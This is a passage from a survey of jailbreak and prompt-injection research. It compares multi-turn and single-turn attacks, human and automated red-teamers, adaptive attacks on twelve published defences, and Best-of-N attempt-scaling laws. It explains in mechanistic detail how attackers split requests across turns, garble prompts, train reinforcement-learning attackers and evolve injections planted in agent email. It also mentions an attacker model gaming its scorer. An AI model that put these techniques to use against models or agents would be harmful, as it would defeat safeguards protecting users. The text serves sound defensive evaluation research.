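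The most obvious difference was that people could send more than one message. They did so in 91.6% of their successful attacks on HarmBench requests. Extra turns can help an attacker because the earlier messages and replies change the context in which the model reads the final request, and because a message sent after a refusal is another attempt. Each reply also gives the attacker information, which takes skill to use well. An experiment that allows people a conversation but limits programs to a single message mixes all of these effects with whatever the person contributes.

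### The same content in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of message format in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They hid harmful requests with a word-substitution cipher and sent each prompt in two ways, as a single message and split across several. The content was nearly identical in both, and no attacker adapted to the replies. They tested 382 examples on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the replies by hand.

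The average success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for series of messages. When the researchers counted only cases in which the model had understood the encoded request, the rates rose to 28.7% and 36.1%. The gap was smaller across all cases because splitting the prompt sometimes confused the model.

The two formats often succeeded with different prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only when whole and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a defence against one format may not protect against the other.

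Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because each prompt had only one run in each format. If every prompt had a two-thirds chance of success in either format, it would succeed at least once with probability 8/9 and in exactly one format with probability 4/9. Half of the successful prompts would then appear to depend on the format, even though the format made no difference. Chance alone is a less plausible explanation for the lopsided result on Claude 3 Opus, but those percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, including five that worked only when split and one that worked only when whole.

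Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared prompts with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation raised GPT-4o's average rate of harmful replies by 12.1 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 1.0, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.6. It made GPT-4o harder to jailbreak with requests for offensive content, one of the two kinds of request tested.

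The newest comparison, *DailySafe* (2026), covers everyday conversations about possible dangers rather than jailbreaks. When the researchers combined each conversation into one request, the main safety score fell by 2.7 points for GPT-6 Sol, hardly changed for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose by 6.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Other attacks do seem to work better over real turns. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) cuts a harmful question into fragments and has the model put them together. The attack worked best in a real conversation on almost every model tested. A single message laid out like a conversation was less effective, and a plain single message was the least effective, though it still succeeded fairly often.

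### Folding the testers' conversations into one prompt

Scale AI published the successful attacks as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It has 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. The researchers removed the models' replies and some sensitive material, but kept the tactic, the time taken and the model's temperature setting.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the dataset to test whether these particular attacks needed multiple turns. They put the user messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three fixed layouts (two lists and one that looked like computer code), and compared these prompts with the original messages sent one at a time. GPT-4o scored the replies with the StrongREJECT method, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success.

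| Target | Original conversation | One prompt, by layout | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where single prompts beat the conversations on every model, but there the single prompt has three attempts and the conversation has one. With one attempt each, the two formats are about equal, averaging 77% for the conversations and 79% for a single layout over the four models. On Llama 3 70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversation.

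The single prompts also got the maximum score less often in most cases. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations ended in a reply with the maximum score, compared with 16% to 23% of the single prompts. A model that has to answer five questions at once may give less detail on each. The single prompts were also easier to detect. Llama Guard 3 missed 57% to 59% of them, depending on the layout, compared with 66% of the conversations.

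These results suggest that most of the finished attacks gained little from being spread over several turns. A few tactics were exceptions, such as those that respond to a refusal, which make little sense in a prompt written before the model has refused anything. However, the testers had needed conversation to develop the attacks. A person may spend four messages finding out what the model will discuss and then use the answer in the fifth. Once the whole sequence is written down, it may work as a single prompt, just as a GCG suffix works without the search that found it. The experiment therefore shows only that delivering an attack, as opposed to discovering it, rarely requires several turns.

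*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* suggests why the format matters so little. Microsoft researchers trained a classifier on single-prompt examples to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's internal states. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had carried out by hand. The classifier usually labelled a much smaller share of an answer's tokens as harmful when the model's context included the previous exchange than when it held only the last question and answer. Adding more of the conversation lowered the share further.

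They also put each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. It matters that the text around the request looks harmless, but whether the model wrote that text or a user pasted it in seems to make little difference. This isn't a practical shortcut, because an attacker would normally have to hold the conversation first to get the model's replies.

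### Extra turns as extra attempts

Some researchers have found a much larger advantage for conversations. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and the use of feedback. But five turns also give the attacker five opportunities. If each one had an independent 35% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

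1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 88%

Repeated attempts on the same request aren't really independent, so retries alone would probably achieve less than this. Still, the comparison can't show how much the conversation added without a control in which the attacker gets five separate single-message attempts.

A closer comparison comes from *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against an AI agent with access to tools. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one. The single-turn attacker could write longer messages, but it settled on about 70 tokens. It apparently learned to make direct requests that worked without gradual persuasion.

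Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, looked at what drives the success of five automated multi-turn attacks. They first ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests with its original settings, allowing up to 50 messages to the target. Then they limited every attack to ten messages, with no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-5:

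| Attack | Original settings and judge | At most ten messages | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The two attacks with the highest original success rates finished in third and last place. Chain of Attack's original rate had depended heavily on backtracking and retrying, and Foot-in-the-Door's on a lenient judge. Crescendo rose from last place to second, and it came first on the three older models tested.

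Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks. How an attack wrote its messages affected the success rate more than its rules for retrying, revising and restarting did. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, write each message after seeing the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. With only five attacks, this pattern could have other causes, but it fits the idea that a conversation helps an attacker most when the attacker responds to the target's replies.

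The advantage of multi-turn attacks can also come almost entirely from one tactic. In *APort Vault* (2026), people tried to get a payment agent to make unauthorised transfers. In the category that relied on forged receipts, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. Success rates in the other categories hardly changed. An average across all categories would have suggested that conversation made attacks in general more effective.

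An automated attack that allows many turns can succeed against recent models in the first one. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 automated conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The fourth, on GPT-5.2, came after the model refused and the attacker reframed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a rate.

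### A model in the tester's place

To separate the person from the conversation, an experiment would have people and programs attack the same defence, each with and without turns. Nobody has done this for RR under uniform conditions, but two studies supply three of the four results:

| Attacker | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | not tested | 51.7% |
| Attacker model | 5.4% (PAIR) | 54.2% (Crescendo) |

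The Crescendo figure comes from the Microsoft researchers, who ran an automated version of the attack against the same circuit-breaker model. Li, Han and colleagues had left Crescendo out because its code was not yet available. On this evidence, an attacking model that can hold a conversation does about as well as an experienced human tester, and the apparent human advantage over PAIR disappears.

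Crescendo's success rate and the testers' are only roughly comparable. Crescendo had 20 attempts at each of just ten requests, and its rate is a share of those attempts, while the testers' rate is a share of 240 requests. The automated scorer also made mistakes, whereas people checked the testers' results. Crescendo's attacker model may also have been more capable than PAIR's.

Still, the gap between 5% and 54% is too large to dismiss, and retries can't easily explain it, because PAIR also makes many attempts and reads the replies. But PAIR's target doesn't see the earlier attempts, while Crescendo's target keeps the earlier exchanges in its context, and RR was trained on single-turn examples. This looks like mismatched generalization. Turns may matter less on models without a defence like RR, such as those that Ha and colleagues tested.

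Li, Han and colleagues didn't test humans under a one-message limit, which would have revealed the most about human skill, but they suggested doing so in future work. About 8% of the testers' successes took only one message, but this doesn't measure how well they would have done under such a limit, because they had no reason to keep to one. The study also had no inexperienced testers for comparison, so we can't tell from its results how much experience matters.

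Other evidence suggests that attacker models have caught up with people. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), citing work by Kritz and colleagues, reports that the most capable attacker models match experienced human red-teamers. It adds that people often miss the unnatural but effective inputs that gradient searches find. So even though the human testers had 516 successes to GCG's 98, they wouldn't necessarily have found everything GCG did.

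### The dataset on newer models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, replayed the human conversations on five models newer than Llama 3 8B, the model the testers had attacked. They sent the recorded user messages in order, up to ten times for each conversation, and had two language models, Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini, judge the replies.

| Target | Llama Guard, one try | GPT-4o mini, one try | Llama Guard, ten tries | GPT-4o mini, ten tries |
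|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 70% | 56% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40% | 68% | 65% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 51% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 17% | 71% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29% | 5% | 61% | 26% |

The two judges disagree enough to rank the models differently. Song and colleagues compared both judges with human labels on a different set of conversations. The GPT judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on replies from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, less than half the time on Llama's, and about 14% of the time on replies from the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Llama Guard agreed with people 77% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. If the judge that agreed with people more often on each model is roughly right, the old conversations still succeeded on the first try 29% to 70% of the time.

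The attacks that Song and colleagues trained language models to write mostly did better than the human conversations. On GPT-4.1 mini, they succeeded 75% of the time according to Llama Guard and 80% according to the GPT judge, compared with 40% and 70% for the human ones. This doesn't show that the models are better attackers than the testers, because the researchers kept only the generated conversations that had already worked well on several target models, while the testers had written theirs to break particular defences on Llama 3 8B.

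All five targets are small or low-cost models, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond. The replayed messages also stay the same whatever the new model writes. If GPT-4.1 mini refuses the third message, the software still sends the fourth, even if that message refers to an answer the model never gave. A live tester would have changed the next message, so the replayed conversations probably understate what people could do against these models.

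## Four kinds of adaptive attack against twelve defences

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, which, like recorded conversations, can't respond to a new model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and people competing for prizes. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

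### The twelve defences

The researchers did not run every kind of attack on every defence:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Evolutionary search, people |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Evolutionary search, people |
| RPO (robust prompt optimization) | Adds an optimized protective string to the prompt | GCG, reinforcement learning |
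| Circuit breakers | Disrupt internal states associated with harmful output | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside marked data | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answering the user over obeying injected text | Evolutionary search, people |
| Protect AI, Prompt-Guard 2, PIGuard | Small classifiers that flag suspicious text | Evolutionary search, people |
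| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Evolutionary search, people |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | Evolutionary search, people |

RPO and circuit breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the researchers tested them on HarmBench requests. The other ten are defences against prompt injection. The study includes no human attacks on a jailbreak defence. It also doesn't show how reinforcement learning ranks against evolutionary search, because the researchers never used both on the same defence.

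The evolutionary search and the human attacks used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model acts as an agent with simulated email, calendars, files and travel bookings. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker injects an instruction to do something else, such as send an email to a stranger. A program then checks whether the agent did it. This avoids most of the problems with judges, because the program can check directly whether the email was sent.

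### Training the attacker on its own scores

The reinforcement-learning attack begins much like PAIR. An attacker model with no safety training receives its goal and the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. It then revises its candidate attack after each response and score. A session lasts five rounds, and the best of the five scores counts as its result.

PAIR's attacker model never changes. Here the software runs 32 sessions for each sample, or 160 candidates, and adjusts the attacker model's weights to favour what it wrote in the better sessions. The adjustment uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If Rᵢ is the score of session i, the session's advantage is

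Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean score) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores)

Training makes text from sessions with a positive advantage more probable and text from those with a negative advantage less probable. If four sessions score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the last session has an advantage of 1.7 and the others have −0.7, −0.7 and −0.3. If all four had scored zero, there would be no difference to learn from.

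The researchers therefore gave partial credit. For RPO and circuit breakers, the score combined the probability the target model assigned to a harmful text with a rating from HarmBench's classifier. Reinforcement learning can work from the target model's replies alone, but in these experiments it also used token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal.

The attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, on 100% against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. For Data Sentinel, the researchers tried to switch a model from one classification task to another, for example from judging the sentiment of a text to detecting spam. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. The first attempts on Data Sentinel all failed. Midway through training, the attacker model found a few injections that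 partly worked, then quickly improved them.

An attacker model can also learn to exploit the score. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This scored well but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that classifiers such as HarmBench's can be exploited in the same way. That classifier's rating was part of the score for both jailbreak defences, so some of the successes against them may be replies that the classifier rated highly but that gave little harmful help.

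### Evolving injections with a language model

The evolutionary search leaves the attacker model's weights alone and stores what it has learned in a database of past attempts. It repeats four steps:

1. The software draws some past injections from the database, including both high-scoring and random ones.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the "mutator", reads them along with their scores and the agent's responses, and writes new injections.
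3. The software plants each new injection and runs the agent. A critic model rates the result from 1 to 10.
4. The new injections enter the database, which keeps the best one for each combination of length and diversity.

The last step keeps one successful style from displacing the others. TAP has no such safeguard, so its surviving prompts may all be variations on one idea. When the defence was a filter, the mutator also received the filter's decision and confidence for each injection.

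The search could send up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. This table compares its success rates with those of a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
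| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt-Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios when there was no defence. Anyone who relied on the fixed attack alone would have concluded that the model was safe and that every defence was perfect.

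Success rates above 90% also depended on the model. Attacks on the seven defences in the table succeed 90% of the time on average with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 64% with GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor lowered the rate by 19 to 28 percentage points. The researchers believe that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try this. PIGuard withstood the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74% without it.

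A description of how MELON works raised the search's success rate against it on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% of scenarios to 95%. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers noticed only tactics that were already public. The search apparently did better than fixed attacks because it fitted known tactics to the scenario and the defence.

### One experiment with gradients

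Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because the attacker has to turn gradients into whole tokens. Yet they ran GCG on only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, nearly as often as reinforcement learning (98%).

This result doesn't support the claim that gradients are unreliable, but it doesn't refute it either, because RPO may be an easy case. RPO adds a string to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A better test would have included StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers, all of which have public weights. Other researchers have attacked these or closely related defences with gradients.

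*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeds in about 60% of cases against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign, which Meta-SecAlign builds on. Pandya and colleagues also compared GCG with a version that ignores the gradient and found that the loss fell about equally fast with both. This agrees with the random-token experiment by Hofer and colleagues.

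Pandya and colleagues then still used gradients but changed the loss. Language models use attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Their attack, ASTRA, looks for tokens that draw the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else, rather than tokens that make a particular output probable. A model has many attention heads, which do this weighting in parallel, so ASTRA uses gradients to find the ones where a small change most affects the output the attacker wants. It succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model. ASTRA was allowed 25 tokens, compared with 20 in SecAlign's original tests, and extra tokens also helped GCG, though less.

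Results on Meta-SecAlign itself favour gradient-based attacks even more. In *Claudini*, AI agents rewrote gradient-based algorithms, and the best of the new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions against the 70B model. The best earlier method reached 82% after extensive tuning. The attacks had to make the model print a single word, which is probably easier than making an agent carry out an action with the right details.

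Adapted attacks also did much better than standard ones against circuit breakers. In Scale AI's experiment, GCG with default settings almost always failed against them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a gradient attack by Schwinn and Geisler that succeeded every time on both published circuit-breaker models. That attack changed the numerical representation of the input directly, so it didn't have to produce real tokens.

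Standard GCG does seem unreliable, but most of the evidence comes from outside the study. On AgentDojo tasks with Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues measured a success rate of 23.0% for GCG and 44.6% for TAP, and each GCG run took more than twice as long as a TAP run. Not all gradient attacks seem unreliable, though. The researchers who adapted the loss or the algorithm to the problem broke defences that had stopped GCG, much as the evolutionary search broke defences that had stopped fixed injections.

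### Hundreds of people and one search

The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could see the user's task and the action they had to make the agent take, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They did not know which model they faced or that a defence might be present. Shorter injections earned more points, and the shortest on each challenge won $200.

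The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%) within 800 queries.

The humans' 100% is a pooled result, however. Suppose that 500 people attack a scenario independently and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

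1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking any given scenario, together they would have an 83% chance of breaking all 29. The group would match the search's 69% on a typical scenario if each person had only a 0.23% chance. Real entrants differ in skill and know many of the same tactics, and usually fewer than 500 tried any one scenario, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But it shows that a perfect score for the crowd is very weak evidence of how good any one person is.

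Some challenges were hard even for the crowd. With GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%, so fewer than one in 2,000 worked. At least one must have worked if people beat every challenge, as the researchers report.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Picking the best of three people favours the humans, since the search had only one run per scenario. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of two runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others. Still, the researchers saw large differences between runs and expect restarting the search to help considerably.

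Nasr and colleagues also found that people, taken together, needed fewer queries than the search. But the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded within a given number of queries. A limit of 50 queries therefore seems to allow 50 for each of several hundred people, compared with 50 in total for the search.

The paper lists other reasons for caution. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit large numbers of attempts, perhaps with a script, so an average over entrants would understate what experts can do. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. And a query takes a program very little time, while a person may spend minutes writing one.

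The share of submissions that succeeded is no better a measure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without a defence and 23.8% with Prompt-Guard 2, although a filter is unlikely to make attacks easier. The scoring may explain this, because it gave people a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of an injection that already worked.

The single search missed about a third of the weaknesses that the crowd found, which is a good reason to include people in a test. It is still unclear whether a skilled person beats a search of this kind, because one of the three people did better than it and two did worse.

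### Why a defence needs an adaptive test

A similar debate took place earlier in computer vision, where the standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent, is far more reliable than a person at finding small changes to an image that fool a classifier. Nasr and colleagues argue that automatic attacks are less dependable on text, that human attackers are often more successful there, and that testing a defence resembles traditional computer security, in which experts write an attack for one particular system.

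Attacks on image classifiers have also needed human judgment. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen image-classifier defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. They had a powerful algorithm, but they still had to work out how to adapt it to each defence.

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so any set of test attacks gives only a minimum for how often a defence can fail. With a fixed set, that minimum may be far too low, because developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, and this is the argument for adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues accept that their own attacks also give only a minimum, so a defence that survives them hasn't been proved secure. They don't want developers to treat those attacks as a new benchmark to pass.

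Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that the original tests of several defences, including StruQ and SecAlign, mostly used a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed word. With more varied instructions, StruQ and SecAlign were vulnerable even to existing attacks, and more so to adaptive ones. Prompt-Guard also largely failed under adaptive attack. Jia and colleagues published these results several months before the twelve-defence study, so the finding doesn't depend on one team or one attack.

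They also ask developers to report how often a filter flags harmless text. A common summary score for filters measures only whether harmful texts tend to rank as more suspicious than harmless ones. A filter can score well and still have no usable threshold, because any setting that catches most attacks also blocks too much harmless text.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence. They advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

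### Later tests

Outsiders have had difficulty reproducing the evolutionary search because its code is not public. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) rebuilt it from the description. Their version succeeded in 40% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 36.6% for TAP and 23.0% for GCG. On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, it succeeded in only 13.9% of attempts, while their own reinforcement-learning attack reached 36.6% with the same number of queries.

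These rates are far below the original ones, even though the targets were small models. Chen and colleagues allowed about 260 queries instead of 800, and rebuilding an attack from a written description can lose important details. They also object that the original search uses the agent's full output, which someone who plants text in a stranger's email would not normally see. This objection matters more for estimating the danger from real attackers than for a developer testing a defence.

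*CounterSteer* (2026) reports another adaptive search, with six rounds of rewriting, against several of the same defences. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the search succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% with Prompt-Guard 2 and 17% with PIGuard. On Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73%, 67% and 36%. PIGuard again did better than Prompt-Guard 2, so their ranking seems stable. The lower success rates against PIGuard may partly reflect the short search.

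Meta-SecAlign has also failed against attacker models trained with reinforcement learning. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a simple adaptive attack succeeded on 5.5% of examples, while the trained attacker from *PISmith* (2026) succeeded on 94.0%, close to its 97.9% against a model with no defence. Testing a defence with a weak adaptive attack can therefore be as misleading as testing it with a fixed one.

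The same tests were more encouraging for a new defence called SecOPD, which held a separately trained PISmith attacker to a 9.0% success rate. Nasr and colleagues had predicted that training against fixed attacks would fail, and that a defence would have to face attacks optimized during its own training, as the more robust image classifiers did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes this approach. An attacker model searches for varied injections that work on the current model, and the defence then trains on them. The researchers reward the attacker for variety because a defence that has seen only one style of attack may learn to resist only that style.

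Newer models are also harder to attack by the original method. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences. The only adaptive attack they could find with public code broke two scenarios, and their own broke six (7.5%) within 25 queries. In 2025, the evolutionary search had broken 90% of the scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor. Half of those successes took no more than 22 queries, so it had broken at least 45% of the scenarios by that point. The attackers differ, but such a large drop at a similar number of queries suggests that the target had become much more robust.

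Kurakin and colleagues also report that injections from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These were old injections replayed on new models, so the figure doesn't show how often people would succeed if they could adapt their attacks. Automated attackers that could adapt broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios on a new set of tasks, with up to 320 queries and a stronger attacker model.

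## How success grows with more attempts and with a more capable attacker

Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker more queries and a stronger model at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which helped more. Other experiments come closer to separating the two. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes thousands of attempts without planning which to try next, while a large study of attacker models allows about 25 attempts per request and varies the attacker model.

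### Random variations of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that needs neither gradients nor an attacker model. Software takes a harmful request, shuffles some letters, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters, leaving the text garbled but readable. It sends the result to the target, and GPT-4o judges the reply. If the reply is harmless, the software makes a new random variation of the original request, without using the results of earlier attempts.

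With up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. The researchers manually checked every reply that the judge had flagged. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. The first 100 variations were enough for 41% of requests to Claude and 50% to GPT-4o, and cost about $9 in total on GPT-4o.

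After 500 attempts, the attack with its variations had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the unaltered request, depending on the model. But the attack rarely finds a jailbreak that works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts again, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. They also found no pattern that distinguished successful variations from failed ones.

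Success rose with the number of attempts N along a curve that they fitted with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

### Why extra attempts bring smaller gains

If every request had the same chance p of success per attempt, the success rate after N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded would shrink exponentially. Measured success rates rise much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to variation in difficulty between requests. The easy ones succeed early, so later attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

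An invented example shows the size of the effect. In one set of requests, every request has a 2.8% chance of success per attempt. In the other, the chance is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, each for a quarter of the requests, which also averages 2.8%. The last column gives the power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Schaeffer and colleagues' constants (a = 3.436, b = 0.312).

| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty | Four levels of difficulty | Fitted curve, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
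|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% | 82% |

If all requests are equally difficult, 100 attempts succeed on nearly every one. When the requests are split into four levels of difficulty, the first tenfold increase in attempts adds 16 percentage points and each later one adds about 24, because each group takes ten times as many attempts to get through as the one before. The example ends up above Claude's curve because none of its requests has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt.

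Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. The share of requests with a chance of success per attempt below p is then proportional to p^b. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N, so their share falls as N^(−b). With Claude's exponent, ten times as many attempts leave about half as many requests unbroken. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law because the attack broke every request within the limit, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

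### Whether the curve is really a power law

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent isn't constant. He ran 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models, mostly by adding random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. The exponent for the share of unbroken requests rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken. Hughes and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, since their forecasts of attack success tended to be too low for the models they eventually broke most often.

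Biroli instead models the logarithm of each request's difficulty as a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a power law does. Fitted to 100 variations per request, this model predicted the share of requests that would survive larger numbers of variations to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for an earlier method. The absolute success rates in this experiment are unreliable, because in a blind check people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts of harm on one of the models. But the drift also appeared under a stricter judge, whose verdicts people agreed with 79% of the time.

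In the same model, an attacker can use an extra attempt to write a new variation of a prompt or to get another reply to an old one. In Biroli's equations, the two are equally valuable at first, but repeated replies soon help less because a variation that is unlikely to succeed remains so each time the attacker resends it. With his fitted constants, this happens at roughly two replies per variation for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B.

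### Many attempts by a very weak attacker

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a 2019 model that can barely follow instructions, to write suffixes. In their method, LIAR, GPT-2 continues the harmful request with up to 30 tokens of ordinary text. LIAR collects many continuations and sends each one to the target, without any training or feedback.

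Across six targets, LIAR succeeded on an average of 33% of AdvBench requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100. GCG reached 86% with a single finished suffix, but took about 15 minutes to produce it. LIAR's suffixes were written by GPT-2, which produced 100 in under 15 seconds, not counting the time the target took to reply. The main targets were Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral, which are all old and mostly easy to break.

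Beetham and colleagues also derive a bound on how far LIAR falls short of an ideal prompt writer:

gap ≤ KL(ideal writer, GPT-2) ÷ (N − 1)

The gap is a difference in reward, and the reward is higher when the wanted reply is more probable. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two writers' distributions of text differ. Ten times as many attempts make the bound about ten times smaller.

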